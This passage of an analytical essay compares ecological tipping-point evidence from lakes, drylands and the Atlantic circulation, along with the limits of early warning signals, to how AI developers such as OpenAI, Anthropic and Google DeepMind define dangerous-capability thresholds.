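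The meta-analysis therefore found that thresholds are rarely detectable in these data, which is a weaker finding than that they are rare. Hillebrand and his colleagues state this themselves and write that they do not rule out tipping points. Other ecologists have described the result less carefully. *Special feature*, an overview of papers on long-term ecological records, reports that the meta-analysis found "no evidence" of threshold behaviour along temperature gradients. The meta-analysis covered many pressures besides temperature, and one of its three threshold-like cases was the effect of warming on corals.

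Despite this weakness, nobody can use field data to set one limit for hundreds of different lakes or grasslands if a threshold shows up only in nearly perfect data. This argument applies less to an authority managing a single well-studied lake, because differences between lakes add noise only when someone pools their data.

The data also have limits that simulations cannot fix. The experiments rarely ran for longer than tens of generations of the organisms involved, and a slow feedback may take longer to produce a threshold. Hillebrand's team sees no strong reason why thresholds should appear later, and objects that people who expect thresholds could always explain a missing one by saying the study was too short. But some records cover more time than any experiment. The *Special feature* overview describes several past reorganisations of ecosystems, some of them visible in sediments, that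 followed changes in outside conditions. Finally, none of the three tests distinguishes a reversible response from a tipping point.

### Lists of known thresholds

Steven Lade and three colleagues, most of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, replied in the same journal in 2021. They accepted the calculations but disputed the conclusions. They argued that failing to see thresholds in pooled data does not invalidate the extensive evidence of thresholds in particular ecosystems. A threshold can differ from place to place, and it can shift within one place when several pressures act together. A study can also miss a threshold by covering too short a time or too small an area.

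Much of that evidence consists of collected cases. Lade and his colleagues cite work on oxygen-starved "dead zones" in the sea, work on the boundary between tropical forest and savanna, and the Regime Shifts Database, a catalogue of large, lasting changes in ecosystems and the societies that depend on them. Juan Rocha, one of Lade's co-authors, helped build the database.

Hillebrand and his colleagues replied that such lists do not show how many ecosystems were examined. A hundred documented shifts might come from 110 ecosystems or from 10,000. Researchers who find a threshold can publish a paper about it, while those who look and find none seldom have enough for a separate publication. Hillebrand's group wrote that nobody knows whether the known cases are a small fraction of all such shifts or all of them. Their own data came mostly from studies that were not looking for thresholds, which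 makes this bias less likely.

Some of the listed cases may also not be true regime shifts. A review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh waters found that very few met strict criteria. So the lists show that thresholds exist, which neither side disputes, but give no estimate of how common they are.

The two groups disagree more deeply about which mistake is worse. Lade and his colleagues fear that a manager who ignores partial evidence of a threshold will cause irreversible damage while expecting the ecosystem to recover. Hillebrand's team fears that people who watch for sudden collapse will overlook equally serious damage that builds up slowly, because each generation takes the state it grew up with as normal. If the predicted collapse doesn't come, environmental concern can also look exaggerated.

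Neither fear depends on how common thresholds are overall. People can set a cautious limit for a lake with a plausible feedback and also treat every added unit of pressure on a grassland as harmful. Lade and his colleagues similarly point out that people can define a safe operating space by past variation, a sustainable rate of harvest or expert judgement, with or without a threshold. They suggest using Hillebrand's pooled curves to find the pressure at which a typical response becomes unacceptable. Hillebrand's team doubts that this would work, because responses vary widely even at low pressure.

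### Drylands

Some of the strongest evidence for widespread thresholds comes from drylands, which cover about 45 per cent of the world's land. *Global ecosystem thresholds driven by aridity* (Berdugo, Delgado-Baquerizo and colleagues, 2020) compared 20 features of dryland ecosystems across the globe. The control variable is aridity, defined as 1 minus the ratio of annual rainfall to potential evaporation, the amount of water that could evaporate in a year. A place with 300 millimetres of rain and 1,000 millimetres of potential evaporation has an aridity of 0.7.

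Ecological data show three clusters of thresholds as aridity increases. Plant productivity declines at an aridity of about 0.54. Around 0.7, the soil loses carbon and nitrogen, and shrubs replace grasses. Beyond 0.8, plant cover and the number of plant species drop sharply. Under a high-emissions scenario, up to 22 per cent of the world's land would cross at least one of these thresholds by 2100.

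How Berdugo and colleagues found the thresholds affects how much the numbers mean. For each feature, they fitted a straight line and a smooth curve, and where the curve did better, they also fitted lines with a jump or a change of slope. Of the 24 measures in their supplement, they chose a line with some kind of break for 16, a smooth curve for four, and a straight line for the other four, which were all shares of particular groups of soil fungi. Where they chose the smooth curve, they still recorded a threshold at the point where it bends most.

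The measures that smooth curves fit best include vegetation greenness, which provides the productivity threshold at 0.54, and plant cover, which gives a threshold near 0.8. For greenness, the curve explained 40 per cent of the variation and a straight line 38 per cent. The evidence for a break is stronger for soil carbon measured in the field, where the broken line explained 40 per cent and a straight line 30 per cent. Photosynthesis and the number of plant species also have breaks in the first and last clusters, though aridity explains less than a fifth of the variation in either.

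These results conflict less with Hillebrand's than they seem to. Berdugo and colleagues count a change of slope as a threshold. A change of slope alone would raise Hillebrand's D but not show up in his other two tests, so it would look like a gradual response. A regulator could reasonably set a limit at such a bend because damage speeds up there, but the bend does not show that the system will change abruptly or that it cannot recover.

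The two studies differ on alternative stable states. Eight of the dryland measures had two peaks, while Hillebrand's team did not find two clusters in any of its 36 cases. Berdugo and colleagues tested for two peaks by checking whether two bell curves fit better than one, but two curves can also fit better when a distribution is merely lopsided. They add that two regimes might reflect two kinds of place, such as places with different soils, and that showing a critical shift requires following places through time. In a 2021 article, Berdugo et al. still describe abrupt changes over time as hypothetical and the mechanisms behind the thresholds as poorly understood.

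*Prevalence and drivers of abrupt shifts in global drylands* (Berdugo, Delgado-Baquerizo, Guirado and colleagues, 2023) provides some of that evidence, using satellite records of vegetation at more than 50,000 dryland sites. Abrupt changes were concentrated where semi-arid land gives way to arid land, the same transition that comparisons between places had identified. The source is a conference summary without detailed figures, but the agreement between the two methods strengthens the case for a real change near an aridity of 0.7.

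*Evolution shapes ecosystem resilience through spatial self-organization* cites an estimate by other researchers that about half of drylands have abrupt shifts. In the paper's own model, about 54 per cent of vegetation transitions destroyed at least half the plant mass at once. Satellites have recorded abrupt losses, and the model shows that they could be common. Neither figure gives the share of drylands with a threshold on the aridity scale, because vegetation can change abruptly over time without one. For example, if a severe drought raises the pressure on system A from 2 to 8 in one year, A loses 60 points that year even though its response to pressure is linear.

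### Shallow lakes

Shallow lakes are the standard example of alternative stable states. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of statistical methods for detecting approaching transitions, lists them first among its classic examples. According to the theory, a lake with roughly 50 to 200 micrograms of phosphorus per litre should be either clear and full of plants or murky with algae, not in between.

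Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) tested this on 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and North America. They compared nutrients in the water with chlorophyll, a measure of algae, and averaged each lake's measurements over longer and longer periods. Weather, ice and fish numbers make lakes vary from year to year, but averaging should even out this variation. If lakes have two states, averaging should leave two clouds of points, and a single line through them should fit no better than before. If lakes respond gradually, the points should fall closer to one line.

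With five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll, and the data showed no sign of two groups. Simulated data with two states built in gave a different result, so the method can detect two states, at least when they are far apart. In the main simulation, at a nitrogen level of 2 milligrams per litre, the murky state had more than three times as much chlorophyll as the clear one.

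Davidson and colleagues conclude that the theory "does not stand the test of time", but their data don't support so strong a claim. Only 99 lakes had enough years of data for a five-year average, and the analysis of the middle range of nutrients, where the theory predicts two states, included only 27 lakes. In that range the fit was poorer and the uncertainty greater, though the researchers still found no second group.

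The Danish and American data also support only a limited conclusion because they compare algae with the nutrient concentration in the water, not with the inflow of nutrients. In the lake model of Scheffer and colleagues, the pressure is the inflow, and recycling from the bottom then adds to the concentration. A lake that flips would gain nutrients and algae together, so plotting one against the other could give a nearly straight line even if the lake had jumped in response to the inflow. The data are therefore good evidence against two states at the same nutrient concentration, the pattern most accounts of shallow lakes describe, but weaker evidence against a tipping point in the inflow.

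Experiments on whole lakes add to the doubt. Water fleas eat algae, so managers have cleared murky lakes by removing the fish that eat the fleas. In the 1990s Scheffer and others took the dramatic results as support for alternative stable states, but cautioned that the real test was whether the water would stay clear. A stable clear state should have lasted, but where managers did not also cut nutrients, lakes have typically turned murky again within five to ten years.

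Lags can also look like hysteresis. Fish and underwater plants may take 10 to 15 years to respond to a change in nutrients, and phosphorus stored in the sediment keeps entering the water after the inflow drops. A lake that recovers along a different path from its decline, as Lake Veluwe did, might have two stable states or might just be responding slowly. The pressure-response curve looks the same for years in either case, and it can take decades of observation to tell them apart.

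### Limits that become targets

Hillebrand's team also objects that environmental limits, whether or not they are based on a threshold, tend to become targets, as speed limits do on roads. Governments regularly set total fish catches above the level scientists recommend. When scientists give a range because they are uncertain, the quotas end up towards its upper end. Farmers similarly apply pesticides at the highest permitted amounts, even where they could use half as much or less without a detectable loss of yield or more weeds. One of the studies the team cites found that herbicides eliminated rare plants without raising wheat yields.

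Lade and his colleagues had argued the opposite, that knowing of a possible threshold makes people careful. Their evidence includes experiments in Colombian fishing communities, where participants avoided a threshold without knowing exactly where it was, and a climate negotiation game in which players cooperated. Hillebrand's team answers that the participants had been told that the threshold existed and what they would lose by crossing it. A fisheries minister seldom knows either of these things, and also faces people who want a larger quota now.

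The fishing and pesticide examples deserve more weight on this point than the experiments because they come from real decisions rather than artificial ones. They show that users move towards the permitted maximum, but not that limits do harm overall, since catches or spraying might have been higher without limits. The damage from this movement depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the pressure on each of the three example systems is 2, and announcing a limit of 4 leads users to raise it to 4. System B loses almost nothing, while system A loses another 20 points of function, even though nobody has broken the rule.

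If gradual responses are the norm, a published limit is most likely to encourage damage in the systems that Hillebrand's team wants to protect. Critics of thresholds have a similar problem, because a policy for gradual damage usually needs numbers too, and quota-setters can treat those as permission. A tax or fee on every unit of pressure would avoid a free allowance, but it would not guarantee that the total stays below a tipping point. Where a limit is necessary, scientists can state the recommended number more clearly than the range around it. The planetary boundaries framework publishes both ends of each zone of uncertainty, so a government that wants a looser limit can adopt the higher-risk end.

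## Why some transitions give warning and a chosen cutoff does not

Drivers and fisheries ministers can look up a published limit, but people who depend on a system may not know that it has a tipping point, let alone where it is. Ecologists and climate scientists have therefore looked for signs in a system's behaviour that it is about to tip.

People can get three kinds of notice that a system is nearing a limit. The level of a variable is its current value, such as 45 on a speedometer. The trend is how fast that value is changing, so people can use it to forecast when the variable will reach the limit. The recovery rate is how fast the system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance, such as how fast a lake clears after a storm stirs up its mud.

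A variable's level and trend can warn of an approaching limit on any scale, but only if someone already knows where the limit is. The recovery rate has a limit at zero that nobody chose, because at zero a system such as a lake or an ocean current no longer returns from a small push. Only a falling recovery rate, with the changes in fluctuations that it causes, is a dynamical precursor.

### How a system slows down before it tips

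One of the simplest equations with a tipping point is

dx/dt = p − x² + noise

Here x is the system's condition, p is the control variable, and the noise is a series of small, independent random pushes. While p is above zero, the system has two resting states, x = √p and x = −√p. The upper one is stable, because x falls when it is above √p and rises when it is a little below. The lower one is unstable, and if x drops past it, x keeps falling. As p declines, the two states move closer together until they meet at p = 0. Below that, the system has no resting state.

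To find the recovery rate, let y be a small displacement from the stable state, so that x = √p + y. Leaving out the noise, the equation becomes

dy/dt = p − (√p + y)² = −2√p·y − y²

When y is small, y² is negligible, so the displacement shrinks at the rate k = 2√p. It halves in about 0.35 time units at p = 1 and about 3.5 at p = 0.01.

Researchers seldom push a lake or an ocean to see how fast it recovers, but they can use the disturbances that weather and chance supply. The noise adds variance at a rate σ², where σ measures its strength, and recovery removes variance at a rate of 2k times the amount present. The two balance when

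variance = σ² ÷ 2k

A fraction exp(−k) of any displacement remains after one time unit, so the correlation between readings one time unit apart is also exp(−k). When k falls, the variance and the correlation both rise. The variance here is that of one system over time, whereas Hillebrand's variance test compared many places at different pressures.

For comparison, the system dx/dt = p − x + noise has no tipping point. Its resting state is x = p, and its recovery rate is 1 at every p. With σ² = 0.04, the formulas give the following values.

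| p | Tipping system: recovery rate | Variance | Correlation | Smooth system: recovery rate | Variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

At p = 0.25 the two systems fluctuate identically, so telling them apart requires data recorded as p changes.

The last variance given for the tipping system, 0.10, is an idealisation. At that variance, x typically strays about 0.32 from its resting state, but the unstable state is only 0.2 away, so the system would already have tipped. If σ² were a hundred times smaller, the system could stay near its resting state for a long time at p = 0.01. Its variance would still rise tenfold between p = 1 and p = 0.01, and its correlations would be the same as in the table.

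In both equations, a small change in p moves the resting state by that change divided by the recovery rate k, so the pressure-response curve is steep exactly where recovery is slow. The smooth system's curve is a straight line, so its recovery never slows down.

### Moving the cutoff changes nothing

Suppose a regulator decides that p must not fall below 0.25, and later raises the limit to 0.5 to be safer. If someone simulates either system twice with the same noise, once under each limit, the two series are identical, because the equations contain x, p and noise but no cutoff. Any statistic of the series has the same value under both limits, so no statistic can locate the cutoff, even with a longer record or a better instrument.

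Moving a tipping point, by contrast, changes the system's fluctuations even while the system is still some way from it. For example, the equation dx/dt = p − 0.25 − x² + noise tips at p = 0.25 instead of 0. At p = 0.5, its recovery rate is 1 and its variance is 0.020, compared with 1.41 and 0.014 for the original system.

The argument assumes that nobody has yet acted on the cutoff. Once people obey a speed limit, cars bunch just below it, and a stranger could guess the limit from a record of their speeds. But the bunching is a response to the rule, so it would not have appeared before drivers knew the limit, and it can't be used to tell what happens to a car going just over it.

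### Two ways to tie a cutoff to the dynamics

A defender of early warning could reply that a regulator can place the cutoff on the recovery rate itself, for example by ordering action whenever the rate falls below 1. The tipping system reaches that cutoff at p = 0.25. With this rule, the fluctuations contain information about how close the system is to the cutoff. The rule also works when nobody knows the value of p at which the system tips.

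This helps, but it makes the recovery rate the control variable, and the regulator then has to choose a cutoff for it. Nothing happens to the system as the rate passes 1, and a regulator who preferred 1.4 would see the same data. The rate still has a natural zero, but the cutoff is set elsewhere. In the smooth system the rate never changes, so the rule would give no guidance.

The number is also hard to choose in practice, because recovery rates differ between systems that are equally safe. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) point out in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* that the usual indicators make sense only relative to a baseline, and that none gives the distance to a transition.

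The other possible reply is to put the cutoff a fixed distance before a real tipping point. In the example, the square of the recovery rate is 4p, so it falls in a straight line as p declines. An observer who measured a squared rate of 4 at p = 1 and of 2 at p = 0.5 could extend the line to zero, find the tipping point at p = 0, and set the cutoff at p = 0.25 to leave a safety margin, all without crossing either point.

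This reply gives precursors the largest practical role in setting a limit. The data locate the tipping point, but people still choose how much margin to leave. The method also requires knowing the form of the equation, because a different curve would reach zero at a different point. It could help set the climate boundary if ice sheets recover measurably more slowly from disturbances before they tip, but not the extinction boundary, which has no known tipping point.

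### Transitions that come unannounced

A system can also tip without slowing down first. Suppose p stays at 0.25 in the tipping system. The recovery rate, the variance and the correlation then have no trend, but the random pushes will eventually happen to line up and carry x past the unstable state. A standard formula from physics gives the average wait as

T = (π/√p) × exp(8p^(3/2) ÷ 3σ²)

With σ² = 0.04, the wait is about 26,000 time units. It shrinks quickly as p falls, to about 80 at p = 0.1, where the recovery rate is still 0.63. A noisy system that drifts slowly towards its tipping point will therefore usually tip before its recovery rate gets near zero. Global Tipping Points' *Limitations* (2023) describes the same link between lost resilience and chance tipping.

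People can also use the formula to justify their choice of margin. Someone who would accept an average of one chance collapse per 1,000 time units could let p fall to about 0.175, while someone who would accept only one per 10,000 would stop at about 0.23. These limits are close together despite the tenfold difference in accepted risk, as with any steep response.

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems whose conditions never changed and picked out the rare runs that tipped by chance. Variance and correlation had often risen beforehand, as if the system had been deteriorating. A researcher who looks for warning signs in famous historical collapses makes the same selection. The mistake resembles that of a prosecutor who argues that a defendant is probably guilty because a coincidence would be unlikely if the defendant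 were innocent.

John Drake, another ecologist, suggested that this pattern might be used to forecast chance transitions. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied with 20,000 simulated series from each of two models, one with alternative stable states and one with a single stable state, which could not tip. They selected the few hundred series with a very large swing and measured whether variance and correlation had risen consistently on the way to it. Both indicators tended to rise in both models, so the pattern accompanies large swings whether or not the system can tip.

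The pattern would give little time to act in any case, because the warning signs last about as long as the swing itself. The wait for a large swing grows exponentially with the square of its size, but the swing's duration grows only with the logarithm of its size.

The speed of change can also cause tipping. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a system that recovers at a constant rate towards a moving resting state. The system's lag equals the resting state's speed divided by the recovery rate. Suppose the recovery rate is 1 and the system tips once it is more than 0.5 from its resting state. If the resting state moves at 0.4 per time unit, the system follows 0.4 behind. If the resting state moves at 0.6, the system falls more than 0.5 behind and tips. The recovery rate stays at 1, so the variance and correlation stay as flat as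 the smooth system's.

Ashwin's team found the same behaviour in a simple model of the Earth's temperature, in which ice reflects sunlight. They moved the model between two sets of conditions, each with its own stable temperature. When the parameter that controls the speed of the change was 0.18 per year, the temperature lagged and then caught up, but at 0.19 it never caught up. A limit on the level of the pressure would miss this danger, since the start and end points were the same in both runs.

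Some of these cases may still be predictable. If the resting state moves at a steady speed r, one of the team's examples behaves like the tipping system above with μ − r in place of p, where μ is a constant. The recovery rate is then 2√(μ − r). If μ is 1, gradually raising r from 0 to 0.75 would halve the recovery rate from 2 to 1 before the system tipped. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) write in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that early warning signals cannot anticipate tipping caused by noise or by the rate of change. That claim is too strong when the speed is steady. A newer method, in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026), is meant to cover both tipping caused by speed and the ordinary kind. The paper's data include toy models and simulations of an ocean current.

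The standard theory assumes that conditions change very slowly compared with the system. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) report in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that researchers believe climate change is too fast for that assumption to hold in many ecosystems. They add that a system can also tip because of a single large shock or a disturbance that arrives at a vulnerable moment in a natural cycle. They expect that real cases usually combine several mechanisms.

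### Slowing down with no tipping point ahead

Slowing down can also occur without a tipping point. In the lake equation of Scheffer and colleagues, a recycling strength of 1.5 gives the lake a single curve that is steep but reversible. The recovery rate is 1 for a clear lake with no nutrient inflow and falls to about 0.03 as the inflow approaches 0.2. For very small disturbances, the variance formula predicts a rise of nearly forty times. A lake manager watching only the fluctuations would see nearly all the signs that precede a real tipping point.

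Kéfi and colleagues tested this more widely in ecological models. In a model of grazed vegetation, they changed how much plant mass the land can support, which determines whether heavier grazing causes a collapse, a sharp but continuous drop or a gradual decline. Variance and correlation rose in all three cases, though least steeply in the gradual decline. Both also rose before grazing gradually drove a plant to extinction and before a steady population began to cycle. Apart from the collapse, none of these changes involves the sudden jump that people usually think the signals predict, though some are harmful.

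Kéfi and colleagues conclude that the indicators show growing sensitivity to disturbance, as the relation between recovery rate and slope also implies, and that this is worth knowing whatever comes next. Someone setting a cutoff on a steepening curve could learn from the fluctuations that each further unit of pressure will do more damage than the last.

Some false alarms come from the data. The formulas assume that each random push is independent of the last. If the weather begins to vary more slowly, a lake's readings become more correlated even though its recovery rate has not changed. Changes in measurement can have a similar effect. Rietkerk and colleagues describe an ocean dataset in which gaps, mostly in earlier periods, were filled with the average for 1971 to 2000. The filled-in stretches vary too little, so variance and correlation can appear to rise as real measurements become more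 common.

### Tests in lakes and beehives

The strongest evidence for early warning comes from experiments in which researchers cause the transition themselves, because they do not pick the case after seeing the outcome. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added fish-eating fish to a Wisconsin lake until its food web shifted. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, variance and correlation rose as the critical point approached, as the theory predicts. But both the lake and the change being made to it were well known, which is rarely true of an ecosystem that someone wants to protect.

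O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the methods on ordinary plankton monitoring records from nine lakes. They first looked for transitions with the marks of alternative stable states and found four among the eighteen records of plant and animal plankton, a classification they call a best guess. That gave 44 series that came before such a transition and 242 that did not. They then chose the data preparation that worked best on the lakes that tipped, which biases their results in the methods' favour.

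The best approach combined several species and added new data as they arrived. Its probability of classifying a series correctly was 0.59 for monthly data and 0.71 for yearly data, compared with 0.5 for guessing, but both uncertainty ranges included 0.5. The traditional approach, which follows one species through a sliding window of time, scored 0.29 on yearly data.

Detecting most transitions is not enough if a method also raises many false alarms. On monthly data, one version of a machine-learning model called EWSNet raised an alarm before 92 per cent of the transitions but also in 80 per cent of the series without one. If those rates held for all 286 series, about 40 alarms would be right and 194 wrong, so an alarm would raise the chance that a series was heading for a transition only from 15 to 17 per cent. When the researchers scaled the data differently, the same model missed 88 per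 cent of the transitions.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that used records from ten beehives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and collapsed, while five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes, because a strong colony keeps its hive warm and steady. The researchers measured how well a trend in each indicator separated the hives that collapsed from the ones that survived, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

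| Trend in | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between successive readings | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and correlation rose in many of the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the surviving hives too. Falling mean temperature was a slightly better indicator, but it is an ordinary trend, not a dynamical precursor. Ten hives are too few to show that even a score of 0.66 is better than chance.

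Proverbio's team suggests an explanation for the mean's advantage. In their models, a colony shrinks steadily to nothing as its foraging bees die faster, so its decline is visible before it dies out. System C in the earlier example still worked at 95 per cent shortly before it collapsed, and a precursor would be most useful in a case like that. In the team's simulations, signals became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of data, and a one-year record never gave a lasting signal, but badly infested colonies can die within one or two years.

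Both field tests support an earlier caution by Boettiger and Hastings in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). They found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions, and that a model of the particular system does better. But a manager with a good model of a lake may need a generic signal less.

### The Atlantic circulation

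In climate science, much of the debate concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, added fresh water to the ocean in a full climate model until the circulation collapsed. Variance and correlation gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Instruments have measured the real circulation for far less time than that.

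Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, nevertheless used rising variance and correlation in observations to estimate when the circulation will tip. Like the straight-line extrapolation in the example, such an estimate depends on how the system approaches its tipping point. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, gives a reason to doubt such estimates. In his simple model, water stops sinking in one region and then in another, and the tipping points do not follow the standard form, so whether a signal appears may depend on which quantity researchers track.

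Rietkerk and colleagues raise the more basic problem that variance and correlation can rise without a tipping point. They ran a simple model of the circulation twice, once with a strong feedback that produces a tipping point and once with a weak feedback that gives a smooth, reversible decline. Both measures rose significantly in each run. The researchers add that only a minority of comprehensive climate models show abrupt shifts in any given part of the climate, mostly under the highest emissions.

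A review in *Nature Geoscience*, summarised by the Planetary Security Initiative (2025), concluded that the Greenland ice sheet, the AMOC, the South American monsoon and the Amazon rainforest have all become less stable in recent decades. This is a reason for concern even if some of the four have no tipping point, since a less stable system reacts more strongly to further pressure. It would be better evidence of approaching collapse if researchers knew how often the same warning signals appear when no collapse is approaching. Christiansen and Yang (2026), in *On the robustness of Early Warning Indicators*, are testing these signals in climate models with known tipping points, and they describe their reliability in the real climate as an open question.

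Vanessa Skiba led the 2025 analysis with Max Rietkerk. In a news release from AWI, a German polar research institute, she recommends that researchers weigh such signals by starting with the probability that a tipping point exists, then adjusting it for how much more often the signal appears before tipping than without it. If the signal is equally common in both cases, as in the two runs of the circulation model, the probability does not change. The strength of the warning then depends mainly on independent evidence of a feedback strong enough to tip the system.

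## How AI developers set dangerous-capability thresholds

AI developers cannot learn where danger begins from past disasters, because the ones they fear most, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help, have not happened. Ecologists, by contrast, can study lakes that have already turned murky. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, is partly about "harms that have never been realized". OpenAI's staff have to imagine how such a harm could come about, then work back to the AI ability that would make it possible.

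Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an "if-then" commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company should bring in stricter safeguards, for instance against misuse or theft of the model. This lets a company put off costly safeguards until a model needs them, so it matters a lot where the company sets that level.

### From a feared harm to a decision

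A model reaches OpenAI's lower biological threshold, called High, when it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. To apply a concern about epidemics to a particular model, OpenAI has to decide how much harm counts, who might cause it, what help would matter, which tests can serve as proxies for that help, and how much evidence is enough. Experiments inform some of these choices, but each also involves a value judgement.

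The size of the harm is the plainest case. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. There, severe harm includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the first document's minimum death toll is 40 times the second's. Yet the middle biological tier in the newer document repeats the older one's High threshold almost word for word.

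OpenAI may have a good reason for this, since an attack with a known agent could kill 50 people or 50,000, and a model that helps with one probably helps with the other. But as a result, the size of the harm does little to determine where the threshold is.

OpenAI also restricts the kinds of harm it tracks. A harm must be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. This excludes harm that builds up slowly and can still be remedied. Hillebrand's team criticized ecological thresholds for a similar gap, arguing that people who watch for sudden collapse overlook gradual damage. OpenAI removed political persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. OpenAI then added "harmful manipulation" to its 2026 document, but calls its approach exploratory and defines no tiers for it.

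A threat model describes, step by step, who would do the harm and how. For its High threshold, OpenAI describes an increase in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks by people outside governments using known agents. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. An example with invented numbers shows the effect of this choice. Suppose 1,000 novices and ten experts want to carry out an attack. With the tools of 2021, each novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, and each expert has a 1 in 100 chance. Each group produces an average of one attack every ten years.

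A model that doubled the experts' chances with known agents would add as many attacks as one that doubled the novices' chances, but only the second would reach the High threshold. The higher threshold, Critical, covers help to experts only when they develop a new and highly dangerous threat, so helping them with known agents meets neither threshold. The newer document puts minor help to experts in its lowest tier.

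With the same numbers, the threshold depends on how much added risk someone decides to accept. Someone who would tolerate one extra attack every 20 years would set it where novices' chances have risen by half, and someone who would tolerate one every 100 years would set it where they have risen by a tenth. OpenAI makes this choice with the words "meaningful" help and "significantly increased" likelihood, and gives no figure for either.

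A model's measured uplift, or how much it helps, also depends on the baseline. Suppose 10 per cent of novices can complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25 per cent with chatbots already on sale, and 35 per cent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points against the 2021 baseline but 10 against the current one. OpenAI's fixed baseline has the advantage of capturing small gains that add up over successive models, which a moving baseline could miss.

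OpenAI's safeguard requirements also have a moving baseline, because OpenAI may adjust them if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's.

Nobody can test a biological threshold directly, because that would mean letting novices make weapons. OpenAI instead uses automated tests of related knowledge, covering five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which a model may have reached the capability threshold. Experts can then add slower evidence, such as attempts to break the model's safeguards or laboratory studies. The choice of score depends partly on a guess about how well test answers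 predict success in practical work, and partly on a judgment about how many false alarms are acceptable. OpenAI says in its 2026 document that some tests can help show that a model has not crossed the threshold, but that passing them does not prove that it has.

A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the test results and makes a "holistic judgment". The company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Suppose the group thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can do what the threshold describes. If the group acts only when a crossing is more likely than not, it will treat the model as below the threshold, but if it acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing, it will treat the model as above. Both rules use the same tests and threshold, but the second accepts more delay and cost to reduce the risk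 of disaster.

### The thresholds as the developers now word them

OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas. In the table, a "zero-day" is a security flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full making of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
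| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Develops working zero-day attacks of all severity levels on many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a model generation arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

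OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open routes with no precedent. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI describes the Critical threat as "qualitatively new", but this does not by itself establish that anything in the model changes abruptly at that threshold.

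Anthropic has a similar set of thresholds, but since February 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has presented them as recommendations for the whole industry. One concerns new biological and chemical weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of the policy's changes, a model now reaches this threshold if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic expresses another threshold, for AI research, as a rate of progress.

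Google DeepMind includes expected harm in its threshold definitions. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published the same year, instead requires companies that sign it to define their own measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

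DeepMind's wording is close to what Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a risk threshold in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. A risk threshold sets a limit on risk, such as the maximum number of percentage points by which an AI system may raise the likelihood of a given amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, because it addresses what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help place capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

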